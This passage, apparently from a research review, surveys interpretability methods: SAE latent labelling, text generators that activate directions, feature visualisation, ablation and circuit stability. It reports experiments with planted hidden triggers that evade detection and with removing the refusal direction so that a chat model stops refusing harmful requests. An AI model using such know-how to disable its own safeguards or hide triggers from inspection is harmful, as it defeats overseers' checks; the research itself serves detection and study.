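Most of the failures therefore involve texts that people would expect to activate the latent. With only 24 real excerpts, the difference between 79% and 83% has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the imitations could be noticeably worse than the originals. For three of the eight latents with good labels and a sensitivity of zero, Tian and colleagues suspect instead that the generated texts failed because they began with the triggering words and gave the latent no context.

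Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew. In GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, it was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained after the team adjusted for how often the latents fired, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE in another collection. Part of the reason may be absorption, an effect described in earlier research. Training rewards an SAE for using few latents at once, so a latent for mathematics may not fire on algebra if a separate latent already covers algebra. A larger SAE has room for more specialised latents.

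These averages cover a minority of the latents. The team excluded any latent with fewer than 15 firing excerpts in two million tokens. It also cut each excerpt to ten tokens on either side of the firing token, and excluded latents that fired on fewer than 90% of the shortened excerpts. In the GemmaScope SAEs, this excluded 51% of latents at the smallest size and 79% at the largest. Testing on shortened excerpts was reasonable, because a latent that needs a long context would fail on short generated texts for that reason alone. But we can conclude little from the results about latents that are rare or depend on long passages.

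The method tests inputs similar to those already known to activate a latent, and it can find ones that fail to activate it, which reading only the activating examples would never reveal. It can't find a second meaning that doesn't appear in the 15 excerpts. If a latent responds to buses and tents but every excerpt is about buses, the language model will write about buses.

### A model trained to write activating text

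De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, need neither a label nor example texts once their system is trained. They started with a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, and trained it to take a direction v in the original model's activations and write text that activates it. The score for a text x is the highest cosine between v and the activations at any of its tokens:

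s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x)).

The copy learned first from pairs of directions and matching corpus texts, then by trial and error with this score as its reward. Anyone can check a result by running the text through the original model. The texts are quite readable. A different language model assigned them slightly higher probability than the real passages whose activations they reproduced.

The team compared generated texts with the best matches from a corpus search. Some tests used steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Others used hidden triggers that the team had planted in the model. A word such as "Norway", or a three-digit code, made the model produce an unrelated phrase, and one direction in the added weights detected the trigger.

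| Test | Generated texts | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors whose concept a judge identified from eight texts | 95.8% | 61.4% |
| Texts that named a thematic trigger, such as "Norway" | 69% | 49% |
| Texts that named a numeric trigger | 0% | 5% |
| Held-out firing excerpts that a judge recognised using a label based on the texts | 38% | 71% |

For the steering vectors, the judge was a language model that chose among ten concepts, and the corpus contained 10 million tokens. The corpus may well have included texts about many of the concepts the search missed. A search ranks passages by their single best-matching token, so the top-ranked passages can be about something else. The 34-point gap therefore reflects both texts missing from the corpus and poor selection among the texts it contains. A larger corpus would help slowly, since in a related test each doubling of the corpus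 raised the best cosine by only about 0.025.

With eight texts per latent, the generator also activated 89% of 512 SAE latents that it had not seen in training. For 31% of the latents, the best text produced a higher activation than any found in the 10-million-token corpus, so the corpus had not shown how strongly those latents could respond.

The generator failed mostly on rare latents. With eight texts per latent, it activated those in the rarest quarter 62% of the time and those in each other quarter at least 97% of the time. In a larger sample, it failed on 38% of latents for positions in a template and 25% of those for lists or tables, but on under 2% of those for topics. The latents it missed in a similar sample had fired a median of 2,760 times in a corpus of 61 million tokens, so suitable text did exist. When a language model was given 16 corpus passages for each latent instead of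 the latent's direction, its best of eight texts succeeded on 95% of latents, compared with the generator's 89% on the same latents.

A generator is therefore a sampling frame with its own omissions. This one tends to leave out text whose structure matters more than its topic, which is common in an ordinary corpus. If its texts fail to activate a latent, we can't conclude that the latent rarely fires, because the bounds for silent units apply to random samples and these texts are far from random.

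The generator has the same weakness with triggers. It named 28 of the 32 thematic triggers in at least one of 16 texts, but none of the 16 numeric codes, although about a quarter of its texts for the codes contained a number. A unit that fires on one particular password is thus hard to expose even with a generator that takes the unit's direction as input. The 69% in the table is an upper limit, because the team tried each direction and its opposite and kept whichever worked better. Counting both gives 35%.

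The result for labels has a different explanation. The generator's reward favours the strongest match and does not take variety into account, so its texts for one latent tend to resemble each other. For a latent that fires on reports of scientific findings, the top generated texts all described an analysis that identified known compounds. The label based on them was about compounds, while the label based on corpus passages covered discoveries in general. Choosing a more varied subset of the generated texts hardly helped. But the comparison favours the corpus, as De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge, because the test excerpts also came from ordinary text and the labeller was given about twice as much corpus text as generated text. They did not test how well either label predicts responses to generated text.

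### What a unit can respond to and what it does in use

The objection to all these methods is that invented inputs show what a unit can respond to, which may have little to do with what it does in use. Suppose we learn from generated texts that a unit for pets also fires on descriptions of lions in coats of arms. If pets appear in one input in a hundred and such lions in one in ten million, and the unit is equally sensitive to both, the lions cause about one firing in 100,000. It is then false that the unit fires only on pets, but saying that nearly all its firings are on pets is still an excellent description of the unit in use.

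The objection is much weaker when the claim is that a unit never fires on something, or when hostile users can choose the inputs. It is also weaker if the researcher can find the same trigger in real text. For example, a researcher who learns from a generated text that heraldic lions may trigger the unit can easily search user traffic for them and count how often they occur.

Visual neuroscientists have debated a similar question for decades. In 2005, Gidon Felsen and Yang Dan argued for studying vision with natural scenes, because the visual system evolved to process them. Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon replied in the same journal with "In praise of artifice". They agreed that a good model must predict responses to natural scenes, but thought such scenes too complex and poorly controlled to reveal how the system works.

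In *Context Matters*, a study of macaque V1, the stimulus accounted for a median of 10% of the variation in neurons' firing when the animals saw striped patterns called gratings, but only 3% when they saw films of natural scenes. An experiment using only gratings would have greatly overestimated how much the stimulus determines these neurons' responses. *Linking normative models of natural tasks to descriptive models of neural response* explains that natural images that share a property such as speed of motion also differ from each other far more than the usual laboratory patterns do. A neuron that tracks speed reliably in the laboratory may therefore be less reliable outside it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' generated texts also vary too little to show the whole range of inputs that activate a latent.

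*In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* reports that models fitted to collections of natural images can get basic visual effects wrong, including how one pattern makes another harder to see. Testing with simple artificial patterns revealed the error and pointed to a correction. The natural image collections had not represented these effects properly.

Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, argues that researchers who favour either kind of stimulus want to describe a system's behaviour over a wide range of inputs. Neurons deep in the visual system respond to so few images that random noise almost never activates them, and natural images are a quick way to find ones that do. Images from generative networks activate some of these neurons more strongly than any natural image in the experiments did, and they reveal errors in models of the neurons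 that natural images did not. These artificial inputs test a model outside the range where it was fitted. They are also best used this way to test a label for what a network unit computes.

Choosing between natural and generated inputs is easier when studying artificial networks than when studying animals. A neuroscientist can show an animal a limited number of images in a session, but a researcher can run millions of natural inputs through a network and then add generated ones.

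### Do feature visualisations help people predict a unit?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well feature visualisations help people predict what activates a unit in an image classifier. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, they showed participants reference images for a unit, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with natural ones, compared with 50% for guessing, so the visualisations were informative but less so than natural images.

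The new images were photographs too, which probably helped the people who had seen photographs as references. Borowski and colleagues chose photographs because users want to understand a network's behaviour on natural inputs. Their result does not show which kind of reference is better for predicting responses to unusual images.

Supporters of feature visualisation had also claimed that synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to respond. Zimmermann and colleagues designed a task to test this. They covered part of a photograph with a square patch in one of two positions and asked people which version would activate the unit more. People were right 60% of the time without reference images, 67% or 68% with synthetic ones (the paper gives both figures), and 66% to 67% with natural photographs and other alternatives. Synthetic images helped a little, about as much as photographs did.

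Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can be completely unrelated to a unit's behaviour on photographs. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and trained a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. They then built a new unit:

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

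where k is a large constant. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0 and A equals D. The unit detects feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in the network's last layer lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, so the team also examined an unmodified network. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a visualisation for a class, such as "cat", with those produced by photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations were about as different from photographs of their own class as photographs of unrelated classes were. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers is harmless, because a drawing of a cat can have the wrong texture and still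 be recognisable. But the difference extended into layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good visualisation should resemble a photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what we can infer from a unit's extremes. Suppose activations lie between 0 and 1, and we know exactly which inputs give 0 and 1. If we guess 0.5 for every other input, we are never wrong by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, no rule based only on the extremes can guarantee a smaller error. Even knowing that the activation never falls as the input rises doesn't help. A unit with one input could stay near 0 until just before the maximum, or jump to nearly 1 right after the minimum. Both versions reach 0 and 1 at the same inputs, but at the midpoint one is near 0 and the other near 1.

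This is a worst case, and the 82% accuracy in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows that real units are more predictable. The argument applies equally to top-activating examples from a corpus. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside dataset examples. They add that even this combination can mislead, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate a unit's top natural examples too.

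## Why tests of a unit's causal role also depend on the inputs

Researchers are often urged to intervene on a unit because correlations can mislead, but they have to intervene on particular inputs, and the effect can differ from one input to the next. Intervention can still show that a unit affects the output, which observation cannot. If researchers change the activation of OpenAI's full-stop neuron, for example, and the next word changes, the neuron must have had an effect on that input.

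### Choosing the replacement value

To test a unit, researchers run an input x through the network, overwrite the unit's activation f(x) with some other value v, and let the later layers continue from there. If Y(x, v) is the output with that value in place, then

effect = Y(x, v) − Y(x, f(x)).

The output Y is usually a single number, such as the probability of the right answer. There are three common choices for v:

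- Zero ablation sets v to 0.
- Mean ablation sets v to the unit's average activation over some dataset.
- Patching sets v to f(x′), the unit's activation on another input x′, which is usually a near copy of x that calls for a different answer.

If a unit's activation is always close to 5 on real text, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they never receive from that unit on real text. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, so the result depends on the dataset. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on Arabic text and 0 on everything else. Its mean is 0.1 in a dataset with 1% Arabic and 5 in a dataset that is half Arabic. On an Arabic input, mean ablation therefore removes 99% of the activation if the mean comes from the first dataset, but only 50% if it comes from the second. Patching in the activation from another Arabic input would change nothing,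 because that activation is also 10.

Researchers then average the effect over many pairs of x and x′. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that the resulting score depends on how both inputs were chosen, so it is not a fixed property of the unit.

### A unit that matters for one input in ten

Suppose a language model answers multiple-choice questions. Zeroing one of its units lowers the probability of the right answer by 40 percentage points on questions that contain "not", and has no effect on other questions. One in ten of users' questions contains "not". Three researchers test the unit, and each counts an average effect of at least 5 points as important.

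| Probe set | Questions with "not" | Average effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | 0% | 0 points | Unimportant |
| Logic puzzles | 50% | 20 points | Important |
| Random user questions | 10% | 4 points | Unimportant |

The first two researchers would disagree just as much if they tested more factual questions or more logic puzzles, because their disagreement comes from coverage error. The third researcher has the right average for user traffic, but the effect isn't 4 points on any question, and the verdict dismisses a unit that matters a great deal for a tenth of them. Effects can also cancel out in an average. If zeroing a unit raised the probability by 10 points on half of the inputs and lowered it by 10 on the rest, the average would be zero. Reporting how the effect varies, and on which inputs it occurs, is more informative than reporting only the average.

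### Circuits as statistical estimates

Researchers often use interventions to look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that they believe carries out a task. They score each connection by its average effect, keep those with the highest scores, and check whether these alone reproduce the network's answers.

Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and ask how much that estimate varies. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: working out who receives an object in a short story, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year.

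When the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small was computed on individual inputs, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. An effect would vary this much if it were constant on 80% of inputs and zero on the other 20%. Exact effects take a long time to compute, so researchers usually approximate them with gradients. With one common approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

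The team then changed the data in three ways and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits as the IoU of their connections. The last column below shows the average of their published values for the five model-task combinations they tested in all three ways.

| What changed | Overlap, all combinations | Overlap, same five combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resamples of one dataset | 0.56 | 0.43 |
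| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Two circuits of 20 connections with an overlap of 0.56 have about 14 connections in common.

Resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than using new datasets did. This is strange because resampling imitates drawing new data, so the overlaps should be similar when the datasets are the same size. The experiments probably differed in some other way. On the story task, the circuits for one Llama model disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap experiment but on only 15% with new datasets. The other two rows are easier to compare, and suggest that paraphrasing a prompt changes a circuit no more than new data does. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports something similar for models that rate text. In one test, rewording the instruction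 gave an overlap of 75%, compared with 65% to 70% between circuits from two halves of the same data.

The circuits also depended on choices in the analysis. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, mean ablation gave a circuit of 28 connections and patching gave one of 16, all of which must be among the 28 because the overlap was 0.57, or 16/28. When the team also ranked connections by their median effect instead of the sum of their effects, only 10 connections remained, and 3 of them were among the 28. An effect that occurs on only a minority of inputs has a median of zero, so the unit for "not" would score zero. On verb agreement, mean ablation and patching gave nearly the same circuit, with 24 connections in common out of 25.

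Méloux and colleagues advise researchers to repeat the circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap resamples and report the average overlap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if that average is at least 0.8. They also recommend justifying the method's settings and varying the replacement values to see whether the search still finds the same circuit.

Their measure of overlap counts every connection equally, so a circuit can get a low score even if its core connections stay the same and only peripheral ones change. Approximations in scoring the connections also cause some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a more accurate scoring method in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Its circuits were at least as stable under resampling as those from the usual method, and often more stable. But as with bootstrap sets of labels, a circuit can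 be perfectly stable on one dataset and still fail on another.

### Comparing the result with a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that neural network research has a similar problem. Many methods, including some that use interventions, have produced plausible explanations of networks that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Researchers should therefore state which alternative hypotheses a finding is supposed to rule out, and test it against them.

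The simplest alternative is that a random network would have given the same result. To test this, researchers randomise the network's weights B times, apply the whole method to each random network, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small number can be enough.

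The paper demonstrates the test on linear detectors. Detectors trained to tell positive from negative film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not significantly better at any layer than detectors trained on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. This is probably because random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, and some words occur mainly in negative reviews. A detector can then succeed by using a pattern in the probe set that the network never learned. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random copies.

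Comparing a network with a copy in which a single block of layers has been randomised shows whether the training of that block matters. *The Dead Salmons* describes beating a random network as a low bar, and an explanation that passes that test may still fail on new inputs. In the paper's formal framework, researchers explain a network together with a distribution of inputs, so changing the inputs changes what they are explaining.

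### Circuits across prompt templates

Most circuit studies use sentences made from a few templates. The best evidence that a circuit can work beyond its template comes from Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied verb agreement in the language model Pythia-1B, using 400 pairs of sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They found a circuit of just 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that moves information between token positions.

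On test sentences, the log probability of the right verb exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.48 on average. Mean ablation of the circuit reduced this gap to 0.76, a fall of 78%. Patching in the circuit's activations from the other sentence of the pair moved the gap to −2.29. Changing the subject itself moves it to −3.48, so patching achieved 83% of the full change. The team then tested the same circuit on other kinds of sentence:

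| Sentences | Gap removed by mean ablation | Share of full change from patching |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| No distracting noun | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 73% | 82% |

The Wikipedia test had only 80 examples, and the circuit failed on templates with an added adverb. The mean ablation figures also don't all use the same replacement values, because the means for the original template came from the training sentences, while those for every other row came from the test sentences. The patching figures avoid this problem and are the more convincing evidence.

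Wu and colleagues found the strongest evidence against a single circuit for the same grammatical task. They identified a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences from many templates. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it.

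They also describe a circuit that seemed to do the opposite of what they intended, but their test shows only that it did not work. In the full model, the right verb form after "The teachers the parent" was more probable than the wrong one by 0.12. With a circuit taken from "The senators like to watch television shows and", the difference was −0.22. In this test, everything outside the circuit keeps its activations from a second sentence, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form, so even a circuit that did nothing would be expected to give a negative difference.

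The two studies may be compatible. In some of Wu and colleagues' templates, the noun that determines the verb is the last word, as in "The teachers the parent". In others it comes several words earlier, and the model has to carry the information forward. Yao and colleagues' circuit carries this information forward, and it did worst on the sentences with no distracting noun. A circuit might work on all sentences that pose the same problem for the network, even if people would group them differently. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies used different models and different tests.

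Whether two circuits count as the same also depends on how much detail researchers compare. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the circuits for two variants of the story task reused every component of the original circuit, with 92% and 85% overlap in connections. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) examines the signals that pass between components. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, depending on which of the two names came first. The same attention head picked out the recipient's name in both clusters, but it relied on different signals, which a list of components would not have revealed. When the recipient came second, the main signal was labelled by a language model as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, the head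 relied on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the clusters depended on the wording of the prompt instead.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that models that did not reuse their numeral circuit on problems written in words almost always got them wrong, but models that did reuse it sometimes failed too.

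### When an intervention has no effect

If intervening on a unit changes the output on even one input, the unit can affect the output. If the output doesn't change on any input tested, it is much less certain that the unit has no effect. *The Dead Salmons* gives an example with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Units A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Zeroing either unit alone has no effect, because the other still carries the value of X. A researcher who ablates one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although zeroing both fixes the output at 0.

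Setting A to 1 reveals its role only on inputs where X is 0, because the output is already 1 on the rest. If every input in the probe set has X = 1, this intervention also changes nothing. The researcher needs both a suitable replacement value and suitable inputs, which are hard to identify in advance in a large network.

Testing a random sample of inputs limits how common the missed effects can be. If an intervention has no effect on any of 300 random inputs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it affects at most about 1% of the inputs they were drawn from. This limit applies only to the replacement values that the researcher tried. For the unit in the invented example, a researcher could usefully report that zeroing it lowered the probability of the right answer by 40 percentage points on questions with "not" and had no effect on 300 other questions drawn at random from user traffic.

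## When the units themselves were learned from a dataset

Unlike a neuron, which is part of the network itself, a latent exists only because someone trained an SAE on activations from a particular set of inputs. The training data therefore determines which latents there are to label, and the probe set then determines how researchers describe them. If training produced no latent for refusing harmful requests, running more refusals through the network won't reveal one.

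### What the training loss rewards

For an activation vector h and its reconstruction ĥ, a standard SAE has the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ),

where the f's are the amounts of the latents and λ sets the penalty on them. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the training tokens.

Suppose a concept occurs in a share p of the tokens and adds a length a of its own direction to h, at right angles to everything else. Without a latent for the concept, the squared error on those tokens is a². With a latent that fires by an amount f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. The latent then saves (a − λ/2)² on each token with the concept, or

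p × (a − λ/2)²

on average over all tokens. A concept that is a thousandth as common is worth a thousandth as much. The SAE has a fixed number of latents, so training tends to use them for the concepts that save the most and leave out the rare ones. The number of training tokens does not appear in the formula, so more text of the same kind doesn't make a rare concept more valuable.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an SAE that Anthropic trained on a large model, which had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller things such as coffee shops or street intersections. Anthropic's researchers estimated that an SAE might need a billion latents to reliably capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes the same problem in an image model,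 where an SAE trained on bird photographs had no latent for purple underparts, probably because very few of the birds had them.

A rare concept may also share a latent with a similar one. Suppose that two equally common concepts never occur together, their directions have a cosine of 0.5, and the penalty is small enough to ignore. If a = 1, giving each concept its own latent reduces the loss by 2p in total. A single latent reduces it by 1.25p if it points exactly at one concept, and by 1.5p, the most possible, if it points halfway between them. Adding a second latent therefore reduces the loss by only another 0.5p. If p is small, training will probably use the second latent for something else and leave one latent that fires on both concepts.

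Common concepts may instead be split among many latents. If mathematics makes up 10% of the text and has 100 equally common branches, each branch makes up 0.1% of the text, so many of them may be common enough to be worth a latent of their own. The penalty also encourages splitting. Suppose that a passage of algebra adds a length of 1 in a "mathematics" direction and a length of 1 in an "algebra" direction at right angles to it. Two latents, one for each direction, would need a total activation of 2, but one latent pointing diagonally between them would need only √2, or about 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by using the diagonal latent for algebra and leaving the mathematics latent inactive. This is the absorption that may lower the sensitivity of latents in large SAEs.

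In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives such effects from the training objective in general. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another latent is also firing, which rules out an algebra latent that fires only alongside a mathematics latent. Splitting and absorption are therefore not good evidence about how the network itself organises mathematics. Dorrell also found that real SAEs satisfy the derived conditions on their training data but increasingly violate them as the data becomes less similar to it.

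The training loss does not directly constrain how a latent behaves on activations that never occurred in training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a standard latent fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. It may separate dogs from everything else in the training data and still fire throughout a large region that contained no training data. If a new kind of input falls in that region, the latent will fire on it, even if the input has nothing to do with dogs.

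### The refusal direction

In 2024, researchers tested how much the training data matters for a concept important to AI safety. They studied the refusal direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot model. The refusal direction is the model's average activation just before it responds to a harmful request, minus the same average for harmless requests. Earlier work had shown that removing this direction from a chat model's activations stops the model from refusing.

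The group trained two SAEs with identical settings, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. They trained one on text from the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. They put the Pile text into the model's chat format too, so formatting alone can't explain the difference between the two SAEs.

| Training data | Variance explained on conversations | Variance explained on the Pile | Latents active per token on conversations |
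|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81% | 74% | 57 |
| The Pile | 75% | 81% | 75 |

Each SAE did better on its own kind of text, but only by six or seven percentage points. The gap was much larger for the refusal direction. The researchers tried to rebuild the direction as a weighted sum of a few latents, and needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than a single latent from the conversation SAE.

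The conversation SAE's latents were also easier to understand. Of the three that contributed most, two fired at the end of harmful requests and the third at the end of harmless ones. In the Pile SAE, the largest contributor often fired at the end of the chatbot's answers, and the next fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent most similar to the refusal direction seemed to respond to any mention of harm, including words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". We would expect this from the loss, because the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful requests to a chatbot. The group also removed each SAE's most similar latent from the model's activations and tested the model on 100 harmful requests. Removing the conversation latent prevented refusals better than removing the Pile latent, and slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

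The group then trained SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen that had not yet been trained as a chatbot. The SAE's training text mattered more than the model it was trained on for reconstructing the chatbot's refusal direction. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed that direction better than one trained on the chatbot's activations on the Pile.

The experiment covers one small model and one SAE for each combination of model and data, so part of the difference could be due to the random seed used in training. A gap of one latent against more than 32 is probably too large for the seed to explain, but the experiment can't rule that out.

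### Moving an SAE from a base model to a chatbot

The same group had found earlier that SAEs usually transfer between a base model and the chatbot made from it. They trained SAEs on the Pile for both versions of Mistral-7B and replaced the chatbot's activations with each SAE's reconstruction. The chatbot predicted text almost equally well with either SAE. Transfer failed for the first Gemma 2B model, whose weights chat training had changed more than usual. It also failed for extremely large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total.

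The two findings are compatible because the transfer experiment changed the model and mostly kept the text the same, while the refusal experiment changed the text. The experiments also used different measures. An average over all tokens is barely affected by something that happens only at the end of harmful requests, so an SAE can transfer well on average and still have no good latent for refusal.

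Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured both changes together. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on web text for six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chatbot added only 2% to 3%. (The increases were small for the Qwen models, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.)

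Galichin and colleagues think the usual explanation for transfer, that the two models have nearly the same activations, is incomplete, because the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On those tokens, the sets of latents that fired in the two models had an overlap (IoU) of only 0.1 to 0.5. They conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing latents fire, which they call feature drift, rather than creating new concepts.

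They tested this on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. In each version of the model, they chose the 64 latents that fired more on harmful than on harmless requests by the largest margin, and used them to rebuild the chatbot's refusal direction:

| Source of the 64 latents | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after removing the rebuilt direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
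|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |

Only 5 of the 64 latents were the same. All of them came from one SAE trained on the base model, so directions already in that model can control refusal in the chatbot once researchers know which ones to use.

This is good evidence that existing latents take on new roles, but it does not rule out that something new also appears. An SAE trained only on the base model can't contain a latent for a concept that arises later. Even with 64 latents from the chatbot, the rebuilt direction left about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. This is consistent with the Qwen result, where an SAE trained on web text could not express refusal with a few latents. Drift and missing latents could both be involved, and training an SAE on the chatbot's conversations would help separate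 them.

A latent's label from the base model can also be wrong for the chatbot if the latent fires on different inputs after chat training, even when its direction has not changed and the SAE still reconstructs the activations well. Researchers who reuse an SAE should therefore relabel its latents on the new model.

### Training on more of the rare concept

If a concept is missing because it is rare in the training data, one remedy is to make it more common. Muhamed and colleagues start with a few examples of a subject, search a large corpus for similar text, and continue training an existing SAE on what they find. For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens of examples to find 13.9 million tokens of web text. The specialised SAE reconstructed activations on physics papers better than an SAE trained further on the whole corpus, and its latents covered more of the rare words.

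Repeating the original examples many times improved results on similar papers but worsened them on physics questions in a different format. The SAE had apparently adapted to the examples' format as well as their subject.

They also used the method to remove a bias from a classifier that sorts biographies into professors and nurses. Its training examples contained only male professors and female nurses, so it had learned to rely on gender. The researchers removed latents that carried information about gender and measured accuracy on the worst-classified of the four combinations of gender and profession:

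| Classifier | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Original | 24.4% |
| After removing latents from the general SAE | 76.0% |
| After removing latents from the specialised SAE | 88.5% |
| General SAE, then retraining the classifier | 89.0% |
| Specialised SAE, then retraining the classifier | 89.5% |

The specialised SAE needed only five example biographies to guide the search, but its advantage almost disappeared once the researchers retrained the classifier. They also chose which latents to remove using balanced data, which someone with a biased dataset may not have.

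A second part of the method changes the loss. Instead of the average loss, Muhamed and colleagues minimise

(1/t) × ln(average of exp(t × loss)),

which gives more weight to inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. If 99 inputs have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, that one input gets 36% of the weight when t = 1, compared with 1% in an ordinary average. As t grows, the result approaches the largest loss in the batch. SAEs trained this way had labels that predicted firing better than those of either the ordinary specialised SAE or the baseline. The average error rose slightly in one test, because the SAE gave up some accuracy on common inputs.

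Searching for similar text requires researchers to know which concept they are missing and to have some examples of it. Changing the loss doesn't require this, but it gives extra weight to anything hard to reconstruct, including noise.

### Training on the model's own text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, propose training the SAE on text that the model itself generates. They prompt the model with only the beginning-of-sequence token and collect its output, usually about 100 million tokens. They reason that web text may contain things the model never learned, and that an SAE trained on it may form latents for those things.

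To measure stability, they trained two SAEs with different random seeds on each dataset and counted the latents that had a close match in the other SAE. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents matched when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% for three collections of instructions and answers. For Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text did barely better than two of these collections and no better than web text. In five other models, the model's own text never produced the highest share of matching latents, and it produced the lowest in four of them.

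The SAEs trained on the model's own text did, however, support more accurate classifiers in 12 of 18 comparisons with those trained on web text. In five of seven models, they also had fewer latents that fired on more than a tenth of random token sequences. Cho and colleagues call these latents fake features. They did not check whether individual latents were easier to interpret.

A dataset of text that a model generates without a prompt has gaps too. In Gemma 2B's generated text, only 0.4% of the vocabulary appeared as the first token. More importantly, a chatbot's users write things that it would rarely write itself, including attempts to trick it.

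### Adapting an existing SAE to new inputs

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) adjust the SAE's directions after training instead of changing its training data. Activations on any kind of text lie mostly along a limited number of directions, which change when the kind of text changes. The method rotates the SAE's directions to match the new ones, then refits them by regression to reconstruct the new activations. It needs about 2,000 unlabeled activations and takes less than three seconds on the two smaller models they tested.

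The team compared several remedies by removing the 32 most important latents on each input and measuring the effect on the model's output. A larger effect means that those latents account for more of what the model does. The results for GPT-2 Small were:

| Method | Recent web text | Financial filings | Prompts designed to cause false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.13 |
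| SAE trained with the changed loss | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| SAE trained on the model's own text | 0.76 | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| SAE retrained on the new text | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Adjusted directions | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1.30 |

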